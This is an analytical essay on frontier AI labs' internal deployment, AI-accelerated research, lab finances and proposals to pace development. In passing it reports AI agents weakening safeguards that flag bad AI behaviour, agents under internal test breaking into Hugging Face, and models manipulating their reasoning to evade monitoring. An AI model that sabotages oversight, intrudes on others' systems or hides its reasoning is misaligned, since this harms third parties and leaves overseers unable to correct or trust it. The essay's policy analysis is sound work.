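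OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents finish tasks from its researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, as EconoTimes points out, so better models may account for only part of the rise. Between August and October, success rates ranged from 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

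OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, though a shift to more expensive models explains some of the increase. By then, agents in the research organisation were doing about three days of work for every day a person worked. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

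AI may be starting to play a larger part in AI research inside the laboratories. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI staff said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that the company's coding agent had helped to produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, when internal use of Mythos began. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. Some of the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure come from Claude itself, so the true share could be lower.

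METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether this work speeds up AI progress. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The 1.9 estimate is sensitive to method and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check it properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

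AI can speed up research without making it misaligned, and nobody has shown that an AI has deliberately passed its own goals on to its successor. But in October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. OpenAI's agents also succeed most often at monitoring training runs, so the company has good reason to delegate that work to them. Many of the problems they look for are presumably technical, but an agent monitoring a run could also overlook or hide signs that the new model was misaligned.

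In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The successor-goals argument is therefore mostly about models that don't exist yet, but laboratories may have little time to prepare for them.

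### What outsiders lose

If the public sees only older models, voters and officials may not realise how fast AI is advancing. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI research accelerate, and by the time others understand what has happened, they can do little about it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) raises a similar concern that governments could miss new threats from weapons or cyberattacks if AI speeds up its own development inside companies. Test results can also warn officials without a public release. Officials reacted to Mythos Preview's test results before the public could use the model, but they could do so only because Anthropic had chosen to announce it.

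If a company keeps its strongest models internal, outside researchers cannot study them or use them for their own safety work. According to the post, public models would also help people reason better and reach agreements. These benefits are hard to measure, and some depend on products that nobody has built.

Keeping a strong model internal could concentrate power in one laboratory. If the model lets that laboratory progress at 1.9 times the old rate while its rivals continue at the old rate, it gains 0.9 months on them every month, or almost 11 months in a year. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the governance of internal deployment, warns that a company could accumulate power in this way without outsiders noticing. Releasing the model would limit the leader's advantage by letting rivals speed up too, but it would also make AI research faster everywhere.

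### What withholding buys

The simplest reason to withhold a model is that safeguards fail, and criminals can't misuse a model they can't reach. Anthropic says that every safeguard used in the industry can be bypassed in some circumstances, and it expects that someone will eventually find a broadly effective way around its own.

The post concedes that keeping the strongest models inside the laboratories is safer in the short term. The best protection against misuse, it says, might even be a permanently wide gap, in which no company releases its newest model and defenders always have better models than attackers. But that would take great discipline and a lot of money, and if someone then released a much stronger model, society would face a larger jump with less experience. The post also says that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that a model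 can refuse dangerous biological questions without hindering defenders.

Rivals can also copy some of a public model's abilities without stealing the model. They send it a great many questions and train their own model to give similar answers, a method called distillation. Withdrawing a model therefore only partly reverses its release to competitors. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for all its customers in an evening, but no developer can recall answers that a rival has already collected.

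Rivals could also use the model as a research assistant, which the post concedes may be the biggest drawback of release. A careful leading lab would lose some of the head start it could have used for safety work. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for advanced AI research, which would reduce this problem if it worked. But such a block could also hinder outside safety researchers, who use many of the same techniques and whose work is one of the main reasons for releasing the model.

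Keeping a model inside the laboratory gives the developer time, but that time helps only if the developer uses it. Anthropic used the months before Fable 5 to test safeguards and help partners repair software. It also began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all internal model use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

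The author would have released Mythos soon after training, because its risk of global catastrophe seemed low. That reasoning probably gives too little weight to ordinary cyberattacks, which can do great damage without causing a global catastrophe. The 15-week delay let defenders fix hundreds of serious flaws and probably did only modest harm to public understanding. The case for withholding a model indefinitely is much weaker. Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones within about four to seven months, so most of the protection against misuse ends once they catch up. Meanwhile, the laboratory keeps using its own model and the successors it helps build.

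The post's author would welcome slower internal use or development, and also concedes that delaying a release might be a political first step towards it. The author thinks people who support delays with this aim should at least admit that to themselves.

### Three ways to arrange access

For models that can do nearly all AI research, the post favors releasing them publicly before the company uses them for that research, so that outsiders have a chance to find faults before the model could affect a successor. Public use exposes rare faults well, but OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model while only employees had access, in the kind of demanding work that few members of the public would give it. The post acknowledges that internal use may help a company judge whether a model is aligned, and suggests starting with work less sensitive than AI research.

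The larger difficulty with this policy is that rivals could use a laboratory's new model for AI research before the laboratory did. No company is likely to accept that unless its competitors have to follow the same policy. Some models may also be too dangerous to release at all. The post suggests that these may be too dangerous even to train, since a finished model could escape or persuade people to use it.

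Limited outside access avoids much of the misuse, and companies could extend it by selling products built on a model without offering the model itself, as Mills describes. According to the post, this misses most of the benefits of a public release. That seems right for public awareness, since the 20 partners who tried GPT-5.6 Sol were too few to inform the whole country about what to expect.

Whether keeping the strongest models inside the laboratories makes inherited goals more or less dangerous depends on what outsiders can see. Project Glasswing's members used Mythos to look for faults in software and had no particular reason to look for faults in Mythos itself. METR's staff examined internal performance data, computing use and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The millions of people who chat with Fable 5 cannot see how Anthropic uses Claude to train its next model.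 A few investigators with deep access could therefore learn more about this danger than the entire public, provided the company lets them publish what they find. METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence for them.

The third arrangement is to slow development and internal use along with release, so that the gap doesn't widen while release is delayed. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a partial slowdown may achieve little. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. But researchers moved other work onto the idle chips, and a 17 per cent rise in use by other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. The restriction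 made sense as a precaution against one model, but these figures imply that total use fell by only about 2 per cent, so it did little to slow the company's research as a whole.

A real slowdown would have to limit total computing power or the research itself, and a company that did this alone would lose ground to its rivals. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, wants to go much further and delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A general slowdown would be the best protection of the three if governments could enforce it, but it is also the hardest to arrange. Deep outside access is much easier because a company can grant it without waiting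 for anyone else.

### Rules on internal use

Most existing rules take effect when a company releases a model. California's SB 53 covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Before releasing one, a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a report on its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, contains the same requirements. A company does not have to publish this report for a model it never releases.

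However, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews those risks before it uses a model extensively in-house. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of these risks, normally every three months. This gives the state some warning about unreleased models. But the company chooses its own standard, and the law doesn't require the state's approval before a model starts doing AI research.

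The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Its developer then has to notify the authorities, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it against theft. These duties depend on the model being put on the European market. An explanatory passage in the Act exempts models used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A laboratory could argue that this exemption covers a research model, and a regulator could reply that the model's work is essential to the products the laboratory later sells. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which examined more than 20 legal texts, found that words such as "deploy" can often be read to include internal use, so some governments may already have more authority than they have used.

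The US executive order of June 2026 also focuses on the release of models. It sets up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities and a process for choosing trusted partners, but FAS, an American science policy organisation, points out that it does not publicly define which models it covers. The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did restrict use inside a laboratory. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, which may have slowed internal use, but American employees could still use them for the same research.

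Liability law might affect how laboratories use models internally, as well as when they release them. The post's author feared that making developers pay for harm would only delay releases, because internal use causes no direct harm. But a few weeks later, a model under internal test broke into Hugging Face, directly harming another company. If courts hold laboratories responsible for incidents like that, the laboratories will have a financial reason to control their unreleased models. However, victims can sue only if they notice the damage, and nobody outside a laboratory would notice a model quietly influencing its successor's training. Governments would need information from inside the laboratories to detect that. IAPS's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* recommends that the US government expand its evaluations of internal systems, and OpenAI has said that the law should require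 laboratories to report publicly on the extent to which AI is building better AI.

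## What happens to safety when revenue lags behind AI spending?

A lab that delays a release or slows its research gives up income but still has to pay for the computing power it has ordered. If customers are also slow to adopt its existing models, it may not be able to afford caution for long. This pressure varies widely between companies, because revenue lags far behind spending at OpenAI but so far roughly keeps up at Anthropic.

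### Whose revenue lags?

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. For 2026 it expects revenue of $35 billion and a cash burn of $45 billion. That burn is about 80 per cent more than the company had forecast, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even though it expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion. The cash figures come from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the company's finances.

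OpenAI's revenue forecasts deserve some caution. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Operating loss, including stock pay | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
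| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.35 | $0.03 |
| Long-term spending, mostly on computing | $856 billion planned | $901 billion committed |

OpenAI's sales are growing faster than its losses. Leaving out stock pay, it lost $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). But its planned spending on computing has also grown. It told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

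Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, well over twice the $4.7 billion of the previous quarter, and made its first operating profit (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). It lost about $23 billion in the third quarter, but almost $22 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge (Phillips, 2026, *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*).

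Anthropic can survive a slow year or two, but it has ordered computing power for a much larger business than it has now. About half of its commitments, or $450 billion, fall due before the end of 2030. It has roughly $200 billion in cash and short-term investments, and four years of revenue at the third-quarter rate would bring in about $270 billion. After meeting those commitments, it would have around $20 billion left for everything else, including four years of salaries.

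Much of that cash came from its stock market listing on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) says the listing raised $81.3 billion, while Dina puts it above $100 billion. Either amount would be a record. The shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). OpenAI was still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round in December. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

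The large cloud companies own many of the data centres that both developers use, and they are borrowing heavily to build more. The Bank of England estimates that they will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank's wider measure, which adds existing debt, leases, guarantees and promised purchases, comes to just over $4 trillion for six companies (Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). This total is the amount the companies could have to pay, rather than their expected losses. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also have large profits from older businesses, so disappointing AI sales would threaten them less than they would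 threaten a company that sells only AI.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". For example, in a circular arrangement, Amazon and Alphabet have bought stakes in Anthropic, which pays them for computing power. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, they could lose both income and money on their investment at the same time. The Bank thinks such connections make trouble in one place increasingly likely to spread, although it judged that the British financial system had so far been resilient.

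### Why slow adoption leaves a developer less time

Developers have to reserve computing power long before they know how much they will sell. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven of Anthropic's computing contracts, worth $630 billion in total. Anthropic has to pay about 70 per cent of that amount whether or not it uses the capacity, because it can't cancel those commitments.

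We can use OpenAI's forecasts to estimate what it would cost if revenue growth arrived a year late. For 2026, a burn of $45 billion on revenue of $35 billion implies payments of $80 billion. The forecasts for 2027 imply payments of $145 billion.

| 2027 | Revenue | Payments | Cash needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | $105 billion | $145 billion | $40 billion |
| Revenue growth a year late | $35 billion | $145 billion | $110 billion |
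| Revenue and spending growth both a year late | $35 billion | $80 billion | $45 billion |

The delay adds $70 billion to the cash OpenAI needs, three and a half times what it was trying to raise in December. If it could postpone its spending too, the delay would add only $5 billion, so the pressure comes mainly from costs it can't postpone. However, a company with fewer customers needs less computing power. If this saved OpenAI 30 cents for every dollar of missing revenue, it would need $89 billion in total.

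On these numbers, each month of delay costs OpenAI almost $6 billion in revenue. Delaying a model for safety could cost as much if the growth depended on that model. Slow diffusion can therefore give hospitals and governments more time while leaving the developer with less.

### Advertising and paid adoption

Advertising is OpenAI's clearest change of course for money. Sam Altman had called advertising in a chatbot "unsettling" and a "last resort", but ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. OpenAI said the ads help pay for wider access on its free and cheap plans, and promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. By August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. A year of revenue at that rate would cover about eight days of the company's cash burn.

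Advertising could affect safety if OpenAI came to depend on it. A company that sells ads earns more when people spend longer with its product. The flattering version of GPT-4o was popular with users who tried it, and a model that agrees with a lonely user might hold their attention better than one that suggests calling a friend. This incentive is a reason to watch how OpenAI trains ChatGPT, but it is not evidence that ads have changed its behaviour.

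OpenAI also says openly that it wants people to adopt AI faster. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports that its goal for the year was to close the gap between what AI can do and how people use it. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, attributed slow adoption to the difficulty of changing how organisations work, including their need for clean data and simpler systems (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*). If demand is simply weak, as Evans suspects, the same policy would look more like a sales campaign. The company has already subsidised use by offering US agencies its chatbot for $1 and giving defenders credits.

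A developer can go further than a discount by setting up a deployment subsidiary, whose engineers work inside a customer's business, connect its records to a model and redesign its routines around that model. This is expensive, but if each month of delay costs almost $6 billion, a developer could spend a few billion dollars to bring the growth forward by a month and still gain more than it spent.

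Such a subsidiary would remove, one customer at a time, the local obstacles that the case for slow diffusion relies on. A hospital might benefit, because experienced engineers can limit a system's permissions and set up checks that the hospital's own staff wouldn't think of. But if the subsidiary's income depends on how much AI the hospital uses, its engineers have little reason to recommend a longer trial. The hospital could reduce this conflict of interest by paying someone else to decide when the system is ready.

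### Earlier releases, weaker safeguards and riskier customers

Financial pressure could also lead a developer to release a model too soon or spend less on safeguards, but there is much less evidence for this. OpenAI blamed the release of the flattering GPT-4o update on how it had weighed the test results, and didn't mention money. Some staff at both companies now fear that nobody can safely release their strongest models, but that doesn't show that a shortage of money caused any decision to release one.

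Developers don't always give in to financial pressure, as several decisions in 2026 show. Anthropic kept Mythos-level abilities from the public for 15 weeks, although it could have sold them. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, in a year when it was losing more than a dollar for every dollar it earned. But both companies could still raise money, and a developer that couldn't pay its next computing bill might decide differently.

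The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more suspicious of Anthropic's intentions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus for investors, he argues that the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the company as unwilling to slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. A prospectus is a poor guide to how a company will behave in an emergency, because the company writes it to reassure investors and avoid lawsuits. But Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If he is right, financial pressure may affect the pace of internal research more than the date of any release.

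A developer short of money might also accept customers it would otherwise refuse, such as a government that wants to monitor its critics. At OpenAI, the documented change is a shift toward businesses, which its president says now provide most of its revenue. Businesses give AI more authority than people chatting at home do, so a fault can do more damage, but they also have more to lose from an unreliable model.

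### When financial pressure helps

Business customers can make safety profitable. By mid-2026 Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 the previous September. A bank that loses money because an AI agent ignored an instruction can switch to another developer, so the agent's developer has a strong reason to fix such faults. But the bank can't tell if a model is hiding its aims, and won't pay extra for protection against that.

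Customers can also buy less when a safety measure inconveniences them. Mowshowitz mentions problems with Anthropic's rule on keeping Fable customers' data as one of several possible reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter. He also lists disappointing models and strong competition, so the rule may have had only a small effect on sales.

A shortage of money can slow the development of stronger models, since a company that can't raise more has to order fewer chips. The slowdown takes longer to arrive if the company has already signed contracts it can't cancel. Suppose a developer has paid for a thousand servers and expected customers to use 600 of them. If customers need only 400, the cheapest use for the 200 left idle is training the next model. Weak demand could therefore speed up research until the developer runs short of cash.

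If demand is strong but cash is short, a developer has a reason to move servers from research to customers. OpenAI's own figures give a rough idea of how much revenue this could bring in. In 2023 it had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity and annualized revenue of $2 billion. By 2025 it had about 1.9 gigawatts and more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt in both years, even though some of the capacity was used for research.

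Anthropic's structure gives it some protection from shareholders who want it to hurry. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on other shareholder matters. So investors who dislike a costly delay can't easily replace the people who ordered it. But this structure doesn't let Anthropic postpone payments to cloud companies, and the founders themselves could decide the company has to hurry to survive.

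### What a crash would leave behind

A crash could start if investors stopped believing that AI companies would earn enough to justify what they have spent. OpenAI would be in trouble early because it needs outside money every year. Cloud companies would probably cancel planned data centres, and developers would postpone their largest training runs. People would still have existing models, so use could catch up with capability while the frontier moved more slowly. Those who think slow diffusion makes the transition safer would welcome this.

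A crash would also leave a lot of cheap computing power. In December 2026, The Information reported that unsold servers and falling rental rates were testing demand for Nvidia's chips, a sign of a surplus even before any crash. If the rent for a chip fell from $3 to $1 an hour, a group with $30 million could rent 30 million hours instead of 10 million. This would help university safety researchers and hospitals looking for software flaws, but also criminals running hundreds of agents. Companies with profits from other businesses would probably benefit most, because they could buy whole data centres from bankrupt owners and end up with more control over AI than they have now.

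Past investment busts suggest that equipment outlasts its first owners. Investors in British railways lost heavily after the boom of the 1840s, but trains ran on many of the lines for generations. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more optical cable than anyone needed. Several went bankrupt, and their cheap spare capacity later helped online video spread.

AI chips left over from a crash would be less durable, since they last perhaps five to seven years and newer ones soon outperform them. A three-year slump would use up about half their working life. A rapid rebound is therefore most likely after a short crash, when the chips are still useful and the researchers haven't moved to other fields. A long crash would more reliably slow progress in frontier AI.

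Trained models don't wear out, and open-weight models would remain available whatever happened to their developers. Firms that needed to cut costs in the recession could run them on cheap servers to replace workers, perhaps faster than those workers could find new jobs.

A closed model is safe only while people watch for misuse and protect it from theft, and a bankrupt developer might have to lay those people off. The developer's creditors would want to sell the model, probably the company's most valuable asset, and the highest bidder might have no interest in keeping its safeguards. Governments could reduce this danger by requiring developers, while they are still solvent, to name a custodian who would take over the model and the staff who protect it, and to set aside enough money to pay them.

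## Which safety strategies fit which view?

A crash would slow frontier AI by accident, and people might not use the extra time well. Governments and companies could also slow it on purpose, and in 2026 many of the people who build the strongest models began asking for the means to do so. Others want to spread AI faster, slow its adoption, hold back its most dangerous abilities, or prepare society for the harm. These strategies depend on different assumptions about the gap between capability and impact, so a strategy that makes sense on one view can look reckless on another.

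### How each strategy changes the gap

Slowing frontier development or speeding up adoption can each limit the gap between AI capability and use, but the results can be very different. Suppose capability stands at 100 on some scale and gains 30 a year, while use stands at 40 and gains 10. The gap grows from 60 to 120 in three years. If capability slows to 10 a year, the gap stays at 60, with capability at 130 and use at 70. If use speeds up to 30 a year instead, the gap also stays at 60, but capability reaches 190 and use 130. In that case, people get far more from AI and depend on it far more, and criminals have much stronger models to misuse. A government therefore can't judge which strategy is safer from the size of the gap alone.

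| Strategy | Effect on the gap | Belief it rests on | Whom it protects | How it fails if the belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up all adoption | Narrows it from below | People learn to handle AI by using it | People who would otherwise meet strong AI without experience | Faulty systems run hospitals and banks before anyone finds the faults |
| Slow adoption | Widens the capability overhang | Harm grows with use, and people learn as time passes | Workers, patients and others whom early mistakes would hurt | Attackers go ahead anyway, and a later jump finds people unprepared |
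| Restrict dangerous capabilities | Widens the internal-public gap | Few developers can build such models, and defenders use the delay | Likely victims of misuse, for as long as the restriction holds | A comparable open-weight model ends the protection for everyone |
| Build resilience | Leaves it alone, but makes a sudden closing less harmful | Defences can be ready in time, and people can recover from the harm | Anyone the defences cover, whatever the source of the attack | The attack comes first, or does damage that nobody can repair |
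| Slow the frontier | Narrows it from above | Rivals slow down too, and the extra time makes AI safer | Everyone, if the main danger is a misaligned AI | A less careful developer takes the lead, and people wait longer for the benefits |

Most real proposals combine several of these strategies. Iterative deployment is a cautious form of faster adoption, and defensive acceleration builds resilience through new technology. Restricting access and slowing the frontier can look alike from outside, because the public gets no new model in either case. But a laboratory that only restricts access can still use its model to build the next one.

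### The turn towards slowing the frontier

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that soon had more than 1,200 signatures. It argues that society may need "the option to buy time" as AI takes over AI research, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing that research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early count in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

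The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause, only the ability to slow down later (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, finds this far too mild. He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately.

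Sam Altman's reason for slowing down differed from the one his chief scientist gave later. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast that developers may have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On this view, the extra time is for hospitals, governments and software companies to prepare.

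Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wants the time mainly for the laboratories. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their written reasoning. He reports that this is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without it. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Laboratories could use this time even if the rest of society did not, whereas Altman's reason depends on institutions that have been slow to use the time they already had.

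Pachocki also says the strongest argument for continuing quickly is that defenders will need much smarter AI to protect people from other AI. Although he favours a slowdown, he steers OpenAI's research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. His position shows why the signatories wanted governments involved, since even someone with his views has reason to keep racing until rivals agree to slow down.

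Three days after Pachocki's essay, Chris Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, set out the company's policy in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for mandatory national safety rules and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. He also expects strong safeguards to speed up adoption, because people won't adopt a technology they don't trust. If he is right, the same rules could narrow the gap by both slowing capability growth and speeding up adoption. But a rule against AI that designs its own successor may not do much to reassure a hospital that worries about missed sepsis cases.

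Amodei went further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower progress now. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's case for pausing once a system exists, although Amodei wants to slow down before models reach the most dangerous levels. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a full stop but proposes a law with a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

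The companies have slowed down a little by themselves. OpenAI had paused some training over the summer, and Anthropic did so too, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported in September. The White House has chosen a lighter approach. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The public seems to want more, since 64 per cent of Americans in an early October poll thought AI was developing too fast, according to josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*

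### What a speed limit could look like

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests several ways for the US government to slow its own companies. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers.

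A milder version would require companies to use, for example, 70 per cent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work, so they would gain little by disguising other research as safety research. A company that now uses half its chips for research and training would have to cut that work by nine tenths, except for any it could do publicly as safety research. The rule would also close the loophole that weakened OpenAI's restriction on Astra, when researchers moved other work onto the idle chips.

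This rule would narrow the gap from both sides. It would slow progress at the frontier, and all that computing power would probably make AI cheaper for customers and spread its use. The rule would suit people who think the gap itself is the danger, but not those who want slow adoption to protect workers, because it could speed up job losses.

Another proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only after a fixed delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. If a company released the model in the meantime, outsiders would have most of a year to look for faults before the model could influence a successor. This would address much of the worry about inherited goals, and companies could still sell their newest models.

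Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors. Their example, a limit of 1 per cent existential risk a month, would allow a company up to about 11 per cent over a year (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>). The bigger problem is that nobody can measure such a risk accurately. Two careful assessors could disagree by a factor of ten, whereas they should roughly agree on how many chips a company used.

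### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, would focus mainly on resilience. Restrictions on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, they argue, because its core methods are widely known and other countries can match the best models within months. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They compare AI to encryption software, which the US government once treated as a weapon, opening a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid most of those limits, and encryption now protects online banking. The comparison is less convincing for biology, because instructions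 for making a pathogen don't protect people the way encryption mostly does.

They also object that restriction relies on a single barrier. If someone found a much cheaper way to train strong models, that barrier could fail for everyone at once, in a society that had neglected its other defences. Suppose one barrier stops 95 per cent of attacks, while a more resilient society has four independent defences that each stop half. About 6 per cent of attacks get through all four (0.5<sup>4</sup>), so the two approaches are almost equally effective at first. But every attack gets through if the single barrier fails, compared with 12.5 per cent if one of the four defences does. The advantage of having several defences shrinks if they aren't independent, for example when one AI model helps an attacker with several steps.

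The main objection to relying on resilience is that it may take longer to build than the months available. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says political institutions move slowly, comparing them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Open-weight models have been catching up with the leading models much faster than hospitals can replace old equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and many local bodies to work together, which they think the US government does badly, and they suspect that restrictions look attractive partly because a president can impose them alone.

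Their case is therefore better as a plan for the next ten years than for the next six months. They are open to some delay, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time if done well. A government can combine a short restriction with a long investment in resilience, as long as it doesn't treat the restriction as a substitute for the investment.

### Rivals, checks and rebounds

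The usual objection to slowing frontier AI development is that rivals won't slow down too. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

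How much this matters depends on how much the followers rely on the leaders. Suppose the leading laboratories are 12 months from a dangerous capability at today's speed, open-weight developers are 18 months away, and defenders need 24 months to prepare.

| Who slows to half speed | When open-weight models have the capability |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 months |
| Everyone | 36 months |
| Only the leaders, and open-weight developers need their models to learn from | 30 months |
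| Only the leaders, and open-weight developers don't need them | 18 months |

If the followers are independent, a slowdown by the leaders gives defenders no extra time against misuse. It could still give the leaders time to align their own models, though it would also shrink or eliminate their lead.

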